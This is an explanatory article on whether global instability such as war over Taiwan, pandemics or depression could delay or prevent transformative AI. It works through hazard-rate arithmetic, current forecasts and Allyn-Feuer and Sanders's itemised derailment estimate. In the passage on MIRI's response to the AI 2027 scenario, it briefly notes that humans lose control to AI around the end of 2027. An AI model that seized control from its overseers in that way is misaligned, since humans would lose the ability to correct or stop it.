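# Whether global instability could prevent transformative AI from being developed

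## What it would mean for instability to prevent transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who forecast its arrival usually assume that the world will stay stable enough for someone to build it, with chip factories open, investors still paying for data centres, and the major states not at war with one another. But a war, pandemic, depression or political breakdown could come first, and it could stop the work, slow it, or make little difference.

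How likely instability is to prevent transformative AI depends on how often disruptions seriously damage the world economy or relations between major states, and on how long transformative AI would take to develop without interruption. Nobody knows either of these. If AI developers need only two more years, they have a fair chance of finishing even in a very dangerous decade, but if they need fifty, a moderate level of danger may be enough to stop them.

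Analysts express the danger as a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 1% for a war between great powers means that if a year begins without such a war, there is a 1% chance that one will start that year. Nobody can measure this directly for rare events, so forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often such events have happened in the past. Four pandemics of a given size in 400 years would give a base rate of one per century, and a first guess at the hazard rate of 1% a year. Forecasters then adjust the guess for whatever has changed since, such as vaccines or nuclear weapons, and much of their disagreement is about this adjustment.

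### How the definition changes the window

A definition based on effects is hard to use in forecasting, because historians might argue for years about whether the change had been large enough. Most forecasters instead ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches or beats people at most mental work, though each group defines it differently. A stricter definition takes longer to meet, which leaves more time for something to disrupt development.

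An October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gives an extreme case. According to Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, the researchers saw an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not see an even chance of every occupation being fully automated until 2116. The two milestones sound almost the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even if AI was better at everything, or may not have thought the questions through. If they hadn't, the gap is partly an accident of wording, and 2116 is a poor basis for a window.

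The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a question that comes closer to defining transformative AI by its effects. The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked them how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale that the writer Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Electricity is an example of level 8, agriculture of level 9, and the rise of humans of level 10. The experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. These add up to a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2040 if a change on the scale of electricity is enough to count, or 35% if it takes a change on the scale of agriculture.

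### Delay, derailment and prevention

Even if a serious disruption comes before transformative AI, AI development may continue through it. The COVID-19 pandemic closed offices and schools across most of the world in the spring of 2020, and in May of that year OpenAI published its work on GPT-3, the language model from which it later developed ChatGPT.

Frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) may also stop for years and then resume. A disruption that causes such a stop is a halting disruption. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war that closed its factories could leave AI companies working with the machines they already had while other countries built new plants.

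In the worst case, work on transformative AI never resumes. A nuclear war might destroy so much industry and knowledge that the survivors' descendants never make advanced chips again. Only this outcome would prevent transformative AI in the strict sense, rather than delay it.

Estimates of the risk often concern derailment, a looser standard that is met when a disruption delays transformative AI past a stated deadline. If a war delayed transformative AI from 2031 to 2036, an analyst with a deadline of 2033 would count it as a derailment, but one with a deadline of 2043 would not. The chance of derailment by a near deadline can therefore be high even if the chance of prevention is tiny.

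### Sudden shocks, slow erosion and deliberate restraint

Wars, pandemics and financial collapses are acute shocks with a starting date, so historians can count them and forecasters can estimate their probability. Slow erosion is harder to handle. Governments may cut trade ties one product at a time, universities may lose foreign students and joint projects, and public institutions may gradually get worse at keeping the power on or enforcing contracts. These changes have no clear starting date, so a hazard rate does not describe them well. They are more like a drag on the speed of progress. They can also make acute shocks more likely or recovery harder, since states that trade less may have less to lose from fighting, and a country with failing institutions has less to rebuild with. Estimates based only on past wars and depressions leave out erosion, and it is hard to know how much of the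 danger that omits.

Erosion also doesn't necessarily slow the leading developers. A government that bars chip sales to another country may hold back that country's AI companies without slowing its own, and the date of transformative AI depends mostly on whichever developers are ahead.

Regulation and negotiated pauses are a separate case because they slow AI on purpose. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). People with working institutions make such a choice and can reverse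 it, and the history of wars and pandemics doesn't help predict whether they will. A pause would, however, leave more years in which a disruption could occur before transformative AI is developed. Some cases are borderline. A government at war might seize data centres for military use, or bomb a rival's to hold back its AI. These fit better under disruption because the conflict between states causes the damage.

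### Current forecasts of arrival

The newest detailed forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published on November 10. The table compares it with the late-October figures on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, and with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Condition |
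|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First "weakly general" AI system | September 2027 (range September 2026 to November 2029) | None stated |
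| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) | AGI before 2100, which the median expert put at 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI | 2047 | AGI before 2100, also put at 80% |

The institute sets a demanding standard for AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The forecast is also indirect, because the panellists predicted when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The criteria that Longterm Wiki lists for Metaculus's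 general system include a very hard Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, and enough robotic skill to assemble a model Ferrari. The Metaculus date is almost twenty years earlier, even though the institute's definition leaves out physical abilities like this. Different definitions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the two groups seem to expect AI to progress at different speeds.

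The panel's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Given an 80% chance of that, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, and the unconditional median lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The remaining 20% covers every reason the panel might fail to agree by 2100 that AGI has been developed, including technical dead ends, regulation and catastrophe, so it is not an estimate of how likely instability is to prevent AGI.

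The forecasters also differ in how they treat disruption. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stated that its future forecasts would be conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. That is close to the meaning of the window, which leaves disruption out. Metaculus asks when a system will actually appear, and some of its users clearly had disruption in mind. In October 2025 the page for Anthony's (2020) question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, listed a Chinese war over Taiwan first among the "key factors", although another popular entry was a joke. Adding an allowance for war to a Metaculus date may therefore count some of the same risk twice.

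The November forecast draws on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal research and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level that month. Their simpler extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

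This is thin support for such a large change of view. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it, and the forecasters warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi accepted the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also distinguished the time until a system exists from the time until it affects the physical world. Only the effects count by the industrial-revolution standard, so the window for transformative AI extends past the date when a company automates its own research, though perhaps not by much if automated researchers improve AI quickly.

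Other forecasts have moved earlier too. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, AI that replaces a company's programmers. By November, he and his colleagues expected AI to replace the researchers as well before mid-2028. The Metaculus median for a general system was June 2033 in October 2025 and fell by more than two and a half years over the next year. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that human-level AI was five to ten years away and now says it will arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, although he acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention.

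The institute's panel answered before the METR report came out, and its dates may be too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The panel's short-range answers also suggest that it underestimated progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open. Still, forecasts that were wrong over eighteen months need not be wrong over decades, and the obstacles expected by forecasters who predict slower progress may come later.

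### Why six years and twenty-four years give different answers

Counting from late 2026, the Metaculus median is about four years away, and six years is well within its range. The panel's median of 2050 is about twenty-four years away. Small yearly risks add up over a long period, so two people who agree on the yearly risk of every war, pandemic and depression could still disagree about whether one will come before transformative AI, only because they expect AI at different times. The twenty-four years after the summer of 1914 included a world war, the influenza pandemic of 1918 and the Great Depression, while the six years from 1922 to 1928 included nothing on that scale.

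The available evidence also depends on the length of the forecast. For the next six years, a forecaster can look at current leaders, open disputes and data centres under construction. Over twenty-four years, most of those leaders will have gone and the chip industry may have moved, so the forecaster has to rely on base rates and assume that the coming decades will resemble past ones. Slow erosion might hardly show in six years but could do serious damage over twenty-four.

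A short window also rules out slow disruptions. To delay a system due in 2030, a shock has to start soon and disrupt the supply of chips, electricity, money or staff almost at once. A depression that started soon but took three years to reduce investment in AI could still come too late to delay the system.

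## The argument that small risks add up over decades

A forecaster can think each possible catastrophe is unlikely and still expect at least one to happen before transformative AI is developed. There are many possible catastrophes, and each could happen in any year, so small yearly risks can add up to a large one over a few decades. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on assumptions that only partly hold for AI.

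### How the risks compound

Call the yearly chance of a disruption p. The chance of getting through a year without it is 1 − p. If the years are independent, meaning that what happens in one makes no difference to the chances in the next, the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T. With n different disruptions, all equally likely and independent of one another, there are n × T occasions on which something could go wrong. The chance that at least one disruption happens is:

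1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

Suppose there are ten such risks, each with a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year. They might include a war over Taiwan, a war between NATO and Russia, a severe pandemic and a global depression. The chance of at least one in a given year is 4.9%, slightly less than the 5% you get by adding the ten together, because addition counts a year with two disruptions twice. The chance rises to 22% over five years, passes 50% in the fourteenth year and reaches 78% over thirty years.

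People have made this argument most often about nuclear war, a single risk that continues for a very long time. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, warned that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations." Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who has long studied nuclear risk, quotes this warning in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* and estimates the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range from 0.3% to 3%.

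He reaches this estimate by ruling out higher and lower ones. A risk of 10% a year would have left less than one chance in 500 of avoiding nuclear war over the past sixty years. A risk of 0.1% a year seems too low to him because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before they led to war. His case against 0.1% is weaker, since its main support, apart from the history of dangerous periods, is that most of the thousand or so people he informally asked agreed. But even 0.1% a year would add up to almost 10% over a century. An earlier analysis by Hellman, which covered only one way nuclear deterrence could fail, gave 0.02% to 0.5% a year, so the 0.5% in the example above is high for a single route to nuclear war but not absurd.

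### Whether the yearly risk stays the same

If the yearly risk never falls, the chance of nuclear war approaches 100% over time. Some supporters of rapid AI development therefore argue that each year of delay adds nuclear risk, and that advanced AI might end the danger by helping to govern relations between states.

But people can reduce the yearly risk. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) compares the world's nuclear arsenals to a machine with two adjustable knobs, one for its explosive power and one for the chance that it goes off in any given year. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) calculates how reducing the yearly risk affects the chance that a nuclear war ever happens. If the yearly risk falls by the same proportion every year, that chance stays below 100%, however high the risk was at first. If the risk doesn't fall, or if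 the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate, the chance approaches 100%.

According to *Survival Strategies* (2008), if each year's risk is a fixed fraction b of the previous year's, the total risk over an infinite future is about the same as the risk over 1/(1 − b) years at the starting level. For example, if a risk starts at 1% and falls by a fiftieth of its value each year, b is 0.98. The total risk is then about the same as fifty years at 1%, or about 39%.

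Over the next few decades, however, a gradual decline in the annual risk makes less difference. A constant risk of 1% a year gives a 26% chance of nuclear war within thirty years, and the declining risk in the example gives 20%. So whether nuclear war is eventually inevitable has little bearing on whether it will happen before transformative AI is developed.

The risk also rises and falls from year to year. Hellman accepts that it varied greatly in the past and peaked during the Cuban missile crisis. But since nobody can tell when the next crisis will come, he thinks a constant rate is "perhaps the only one possible" for looking ahead. That seems reasonable for an average over decades, but a constant rate is less useful over a few years, when forecasters may know something about current disputes.

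### Most disruptions do not stop AI

The 78% in the first example is the chance of any serious disruption. Only some serious disruptions would halt frontier AI development for years, and the COVID-19 pandemic did not. If one disruption in ten causes such a halt, each of the ten risks has a 0.05% chance per year of causing one, and the chance of at least one halt in thirty years is 14%.

| Share of disruptions that halt AI development | Chance of a halting disruption within 5 years | Within 30 years |
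|---|---|---|
| All | 22% | 78% |
| One in two | 12% | 53% |
| One in four | 6% | 31% |
| One in ten | 2.5% | 14% |

The result depends heavily on a share that nobody has measured. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) assumed a share of one in four for an escalation of the war in Ukraine to include NATO powers. Using one in four for every risk, instead of one in ten, would more than double the thirty-year figure.

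The share must also differ between risks. Suppose nine of the ten disruptions would each have a 5% chance of halting AI and the tenth, perhaps a nuclear war between the United States and China, would have a 55% chance. The average is still one in ten and the thirty-year figure is still about 14%, but the tenth risk alone accounts for about 8 of those 14 percentage points. A forecaster who adds mild disruptions to the list can push the chance of "something going wrong" close to certainty while hardly changing the chance that AI development stops.

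Prevention requires a much worse disruption. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese considers only existential catastrophes, such as human extinction, which permanently destroy humanity's prospects. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as the world remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a particular event, such as the invention of a dangerous technology, and does not grow with the wait before that event.

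McAleese argues against hurrying, even though a delay to AI gives state risks more time to build up, because his figures for those risks are very low. He takes them from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord estimates that nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Natural pandemics and other natural disasters add very little. Altogether the state risks come to about 0.003% a year, or 3% over a thousand years. McAleese guesses that each year of extra safety research would lower the risk from AI itself by about one percentage point, roughly 300 times the added state risk.

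Ord worries more about other new technologies. He estimates the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers that humans create, and 1 in 50 for a further group of human-made risks. If the three are independent, they combine to about 8%. These risks could be a reason to want AI sooner, though McAleese points out that hurrying would also leave less time to make AI safe.

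Hellman's estimate of 1% a year for nuclear war is about a thousand times Ord's, but it covers any full-scale nuclear war, while Ord's covers only one from which humanity would never recover. Hellman's figure is the relevant one for a long delay, since a full-scale nuclear war would probably stop frontier AI development for years. Preventing transformative AI altogether would take something much closer to the catastrophe Ord is estimating.

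### Linked risks and cascades

The formula also treats the risks as independent, but some of them share causes. A severe breakdown in relations between the United States and China, for example, could cause a war and a depression in the same year. If each risk keeps the same probability but the risks tend to occur together, more years pass without any disruption. In the extreme case, where all ten risks of 0.5% a year always occur in the same year, the chance of at least one within thirty years is 14% instead of 78%.

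Correlation between shocks doesn't necessarily make AI development less likely to halt, because it also makes the bad years worse. A company might keep working through a pandemic or a trade war but not through both during a depression. Correlation therefore lowers the chance of any disruption but raises the share of disruptions that halt AI. Nobody can say which effect is larger without knowing how much worse the combined shocks would be.

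In a cascade, one event makes another more likely. This can make the most damaging event more common without changing the number of disturbed years. Suppose a depression has a 2% chance of striking in any year, and war has a 0.5% chance in a year without a depression and a 10% chance in a year with one. The yearly chance of war is then 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 10%, or 0.69%, more than a third higher than if depressions had no effect on war. The yearly chance of at least one of the two events is still about 2.5%, because the link adds wars only in years that already have a depression.

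A count of past wars already includes any that depressions helped to cause, so a forecaster who starts from the historical rate and raises it to allow for cascades would count those wars twice. The adjustment makes sense only if the links between events are stronger now than they used to be.

Cascades can also start with events too small to be on the list. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes how a conventional war between two nuclear-armed states could escalate to a limited nuclear war and then to an all-out one. In a lecture on risk, Rau (2026) compared scattered dominoes with dominoes in a line. The first push is no more likely when they are in a line, but it knocks them all down. A cascade might even speed up AI development, as in the encyclopedia entry *Compound existential risk*, which gives the example of climate change raising international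 tensions that then set off an AI race.

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that such links are becoming stronger. He considers a system that stops working if any one of its components fails. If the components fail independently, and component i fails at rate F_i, the whole system fails at the rate 1 − ∏(1 − F_i), where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the components. This is the compounding formula with a different probability for each component. The system's failure rate is below the sum of the components' rates but far above their average.

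Manheim uses farming as an example. A family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and if one of these failed, the family could often borrow from neighbours. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialised chips, internet connections and remote servers, and a failure in one of these can hit every farm that relies on it at once. Companies often don't know where they share a weak point. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut down. Research on firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12% to 13% of the firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain.

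Manheim argues that competition makes this worse. A company can lose no more than its own business, even if its failure damages many others, so it has too little reason to pay for backups. Moderate spending on safety can add to the danger in the long run, because rarer failures let companies build more complicated systems before anything goes wrong. He proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the chance of a shock large enough to cause complete collapse will approach certainty.

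Manheim also says the hypothesis would fail if new technology started to favour robustness in every critical system, if resources became so plentiful that backups were easy to provide, or if engineers got much better at finding weak points in advance. Computer networks are already robust because people designed them that way. He accepts that several large failures at once would be extremely unlikely if they remained uncorrelated, so his prediction of complete collapse depends on failures becoming more correlated. He thinks the danger in farming is probably not yet critical. His paper is a reason to raise estimates of the chance that disruption halts AI development, but it gives no yearly probability, so forecasters can't use it to work out how much to raise them.

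AI development resembles Manheim's system in some ways, since a developer needs chips, electricity, money and skilled staff all at once. But there are several developers, and only one of them has to succeed. Suppose there are three, and each has a 10% chance of a disruption stopping its work. If they fail independently, the chance of failure would be about 27% if transformative AI needed all three, but only 0.1% if any one of them is enough. If they instead buy from the same chip factories and always fail together, the chance that all three stop is 10%. Having more developers therefore protects AI progress only to the extent that they don't depend on the same things.

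### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows the yearly risk, and putting a best guess into the formula exaggerates the danger over long periods. If the risk is known to be 5% a year, the chance of at least one disruption in thirty years is 79%. Suppose instead that a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one disruption in thirty years is 26% in the first case and 94% in the second, which averages to 60%.

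This happens because a high rate can't raise the probability much further once a disruption is almost certain, while a low rate leaves a good chance of avoiding one altogether. The difference matters more over longer periods. Over five years, the chance of a disruption is 23% if the rate is certain and 21% if it is uncertain, so the correction matters little to someone who expects transformative AI soon.

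The same effect appears if a forecaster considers every possible rate instead of only two. The chance of T quiet years is then the average of the chances under each rate, weighted by how likely that rate is. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes a formula that Sozou derived in 1998 for one pattern of belief, in which higher rates are steadily less likely. If the average rate is k, the chance of T quiet years is 1/(1 + kT). An average of 5% again gives 40% for thirty years. For sixty years it gives 25%, compared with less than 5% if the rate is known to be 5%. Over extremely long periods, the lowest rate that might be true matters most. The economist Martin Weitzman proved this for discount rates, according to *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017).

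Uncertainty about the number of risks also raises the estimated chance of survival. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) gives a formula for this chance when each additional threat is less likely to exist than the one before. If there are ten threats on average, each with a 0.5% chance per year of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving thirty years is 42%, compared with 22% if there are exactly ten. But the paper also argues that the estimate should be lowered because we are at an early stage of our civilisation. If most civilisations lasted a long time, most people would live late in their civilisation's history, so our early position is some evidence that civilisations face many threats. The weight this argument deserves is controversial, and the argument concerns threats to survival, which are far rarer than wars or depressions that would only delay AI.

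As quiet years pass, a forecaster should also lower the estimated rate. In the example with equal chances of 1% and 9%, thirty quiet years would leave a 93% chance that the true rate was 1%, and the best estimate for the next year would fall from 5% to 1.6%. In 1985, Vaupel and Yashin showed the same effect in death rates. A group's death rate can fall even if no member's own risk changes, because the people at highest risk die first. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) points out that the group's record alone can't show whether this has happened or each person's risk has fallen. Similarly, the decades without a nuclear war since 1945 could mean that the risk was always low, or that it was once high and then fell.

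### The race between arrival and disruption

All the thirty-year figures so far assume that AI development remains exposed to disruption for the full thirty years. But a war can prevent transformative AI only if it happens before the AI is developed, so if transformative AI arrives after six years, only the risk during those six years matters.

The two events are in a race. Let a be the yearly rate at which transformative AI would arrive if nothing interrupted it, and d the yearly rate of halting disruptions. In any short period, the chance that one or the other happens is proportional to a + d, and the part due to disruption is proportional to d. If both rates stay constant, this proportion never changes, so the chance that the disruption comes first is:

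P(disruption first) = d/(a + d)

Forecasts usually give a median date for transformative AI instead of a yearly rate of arrival, a. If the rate is constant, a is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the number of years to the median. A median of six years gives a rate of 11.6% a year, and a median of twenty-four years gives 2.9%. The yearly rate at which disasters halt AI development, d, is about 0.5% if there are ten risks, each with a 0.5% chance of occurring in a given year and a one-in-ten chance of halting development if it occurs.

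| Yearly rate of halting disruptions | Chance that one comes first, median arrival in 6 years | Median arrival in 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 15% |
| 1% | 8% | 26% |
| 2% | 15% | 41% |

A disruption is as likely as AI to come first if d equals a. If the median is six years away, d, the rate of disruptions that halt AI development, would have to be almost 12% a year, which is above anything in Hellman's range for nuclear war. If the median is twenty-four years away, d would have to be only 2.9% a year, which is just inside his range. The argument from accumulated risk is therefore weak for people who expect transformative AI around 2030 and much stronger for those who expect it around 2050.

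The assumption of a constant arrival rate is convenient but crude. If AI has not arrived by a given year, the assumption makes it no more likely to arrive in the next year than it was at the start, however much progress developers have made. It also leaves a substantial chance of a very long wait, which gives disruption more time to occur. If transformative AI were certain to arrive in exactly twenty-four years, a disruption rate of 0.5% would give an 11% chance of a disruption first, instead of 15%. The six-year figure would fall from 4% to 3%. In both cases, the chance that a disruption prevents transformative AI is smaller than the chance that it comes first.

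Disruptions that don't halt AI can still prolong the race. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this point in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in which AI progresses very quickly with little in its way. Harms thinks such a smooth path is more likely than any other single story, but that something unexpected will probably interfere. The possibilities include tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a Chinese war over Taiwan and strict new laws.

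Lucky breaks could also speed up AI development, but by less than setbacks could delay it. A project with three years left can finish at most three years early, while a war could delay it by ten years or more. In the scenario, humans lose control to AI around the end of 2027. Harms thought 2028 was the most likely date but put the median at around 2030 or 2031 because of possible setbacks. That gap also includes regulation and the ordinary tendency of plans to run late, so it doesn't measure the effect of instability alone.

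Even so, Harms did not expect disruption to slow AI very much. In the scenario Harms found most plausible, a blockade of Taiwan by August 2027 was fairly likely and chip shortages slowed development, but AI systems then helped researchers work around them. Such a delay would still leave more time for a disruption that halts development. If smaller setbacks moved the median arrival of transformative AI from six years away to nine, and the rate of halting disruptions stayed at 0.5% a year, the chance of one coming first would rise from 4% to 6%.

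## An itemised estimate of derailment by war, pandemic and depression

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders replaced the single illustrative rate with separate estimates for war, pandemic and depression. They entered the paper in a 2023 essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, who had advised semiconductor companies, was a research engineer at OpenAI. They put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%.

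AI has since progressed so fast that this figure now looks far too low. But most of their pessimism was about technology, and their estimate of the danger from instability can be examined separately. They thought that even if developers were on course to succeed by 2043, there was a 40% chance that a war, pandemic or depression would make them miss the date.

### Ten steps multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour, which they set at $25 an hour. It must do physical jobs as well as mental ones, so it needs cheap, capable robots, and there must be enough chips and electricity to run it at a huge scale. An AI system that made better discoveries than any scientist would not meet this definition if it cost $10,000 an hour, although it might well change the world as much as the industrial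 revolution did.

They list ten things that must happen by 2043, estimate the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones happen, and multiply the results. For two events A and B, the rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The chance of B given A can be very different from the chance of B alone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it unlikely that the world would massively expand chip and power production in the ordinary course of events, but they gave it a 46% chance in a world that already had cheap AI and capable robots, because companies there would have a strong reason to build.

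| Step | Chance by 2043, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail AI | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
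| War does not derail AI | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail AI | 90% |
| Depression does not derail AI | 95% |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to about 1.1%. Those of the other five multiply to 38%, which brings the overall probability down to 0.4%. If war, pandemic and depression posed no danger, it would still be only 0.7%.

### The inputs for each disruption

For war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2043 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AI past that year. Together these give a 30% chance of derailment, or a 70% chance of avoiding it. They mainly discuss a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would cut the supply of advanced chips. This focus probably explains why the 75% is so far above the 25% they gave for an escalation of the war in Ukraine. They also thought a severe war was more likely if the world was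 approaching transformative AGI.

For pandemics, they multiplied two 95% chances of avoiding derailment, which gives 90%. They expected that a world on course for transformative AGI would face less danger from natural pandemics and more from engineered ones.

The estimated chance that a depression derails AI development is 5%. This combines a base rate for depressions of about 0.5% a year, or roughly 10% over twenty years, with the assumption that half of them would delay AI past 2043.

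Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or a 60% chance of no derailment. Removing the risk of war would raise this to 86%, compared with 67% for removing the risk of pandemics and 63% for removing the risk of depression. The estimate therefore depends mostly on judgements about war, particularly two numbers, 40% and 75%, that cannot be taken directly from any historical record.

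### Why a later deadline lowers the risk

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also estimated the chance of avoiding derailment by 2100.

| Disruption | Chance of avoiding derailment by 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Depression | 95% | 98% |
| All three | 60% | 84% |

The chance of derailment falls from 40% to 16% for the period to 2100, which seems wrong at first because that period is almost four times as long and should contain more wars and depressions.

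It falls because fewer delays run past a later deadline. If a war delayed AI from 2041 to 2049, developers would miss a deadline of 2043 but meet one of 2100 with half a century to spare. A disruption would make them miss 2100 only if it lasted for generations or struck a project that was already very late.

The two sets of figures imply that a disruption, if it happened, would be much less likely to delay transformative AI past 2100 than past 2043. If a severe war has a 40% chance of happening within twenty years and the yearly risk stays constant, the chance of at least one by 2100 is 86%. A 10% chance of derailment then means that about one in nine futures with such a war would miss the 2100 deadline because of it, compared with three in four for 2043. For depressions, the same calculation gives about one in sixteen instead of one in two. These figures are rough because they count all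 disruptions up to 2100, including any that come after transformative AI and so could not derail it.

The 2100 estimate also limits how likely prevention can be, because a disruption that stopped AI forever would stop it from arriving by 2100. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right, the chance that one of these three disasters prevents AI that was otherwise due this century is at most 16%. It should be well below that, because the 16% includes delays, such as one from 2095 to 2105. However, their figures for 2100 are judgements about a very distant period and deserve less trust than those for 2043.

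### Whether multiplying so many steps is fair

Soon after the paper appeared, several critics debated it with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders online. Many suspected that its estimate was an example of what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. An analyst can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each one a moderate probability. In 2015, for example, Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win, into six stages and put his chance at about 2%.

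The multiplication rule is correct, and businesses use it successfully to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product. It gives wrong estimates if an analyst treats an optional stage as necessary, or estimates a later stage without really imagining a world in which the earlier ones have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of both dangers and believed they had avoided them. The critics found steps where they probably had not, including two of the three disruption steps.

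One critic pointed out that the war estimate assumes a world in which chip production has expanded massively or is about to. Much of that new production would probably be outside Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage. The critic thought a 30% chance of derailment by war was reasonable only if chipmaking stayed concentrated on the island. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that they might have relied too much on where the factories are now. If new factories elsewhere reduced the share of severe wars that derail AI from three in four to one in four, the risk from war would fall from 30% to 10%, and the combined risk from all three disruptions would fall from 40% to 23%.

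The depression estimate has a similar weakness. Another critic argued that the historical base rate would not apply once AI was doing a large share of the work, because the economy would be growing too strongly for a severe depression to be as likely as before. He also doubted that half of depressions would derail AI, and guessed that one in ten would. Growth in scientific papers, patents, the size of AI models and the strength of chess programs had not obviously slowed after past financial crises, and investors might cut almost everything else before they cut a technology close to matching human workers. He allowed, however, that a fall in investment could do more harm once the leading models became extremely expensive.

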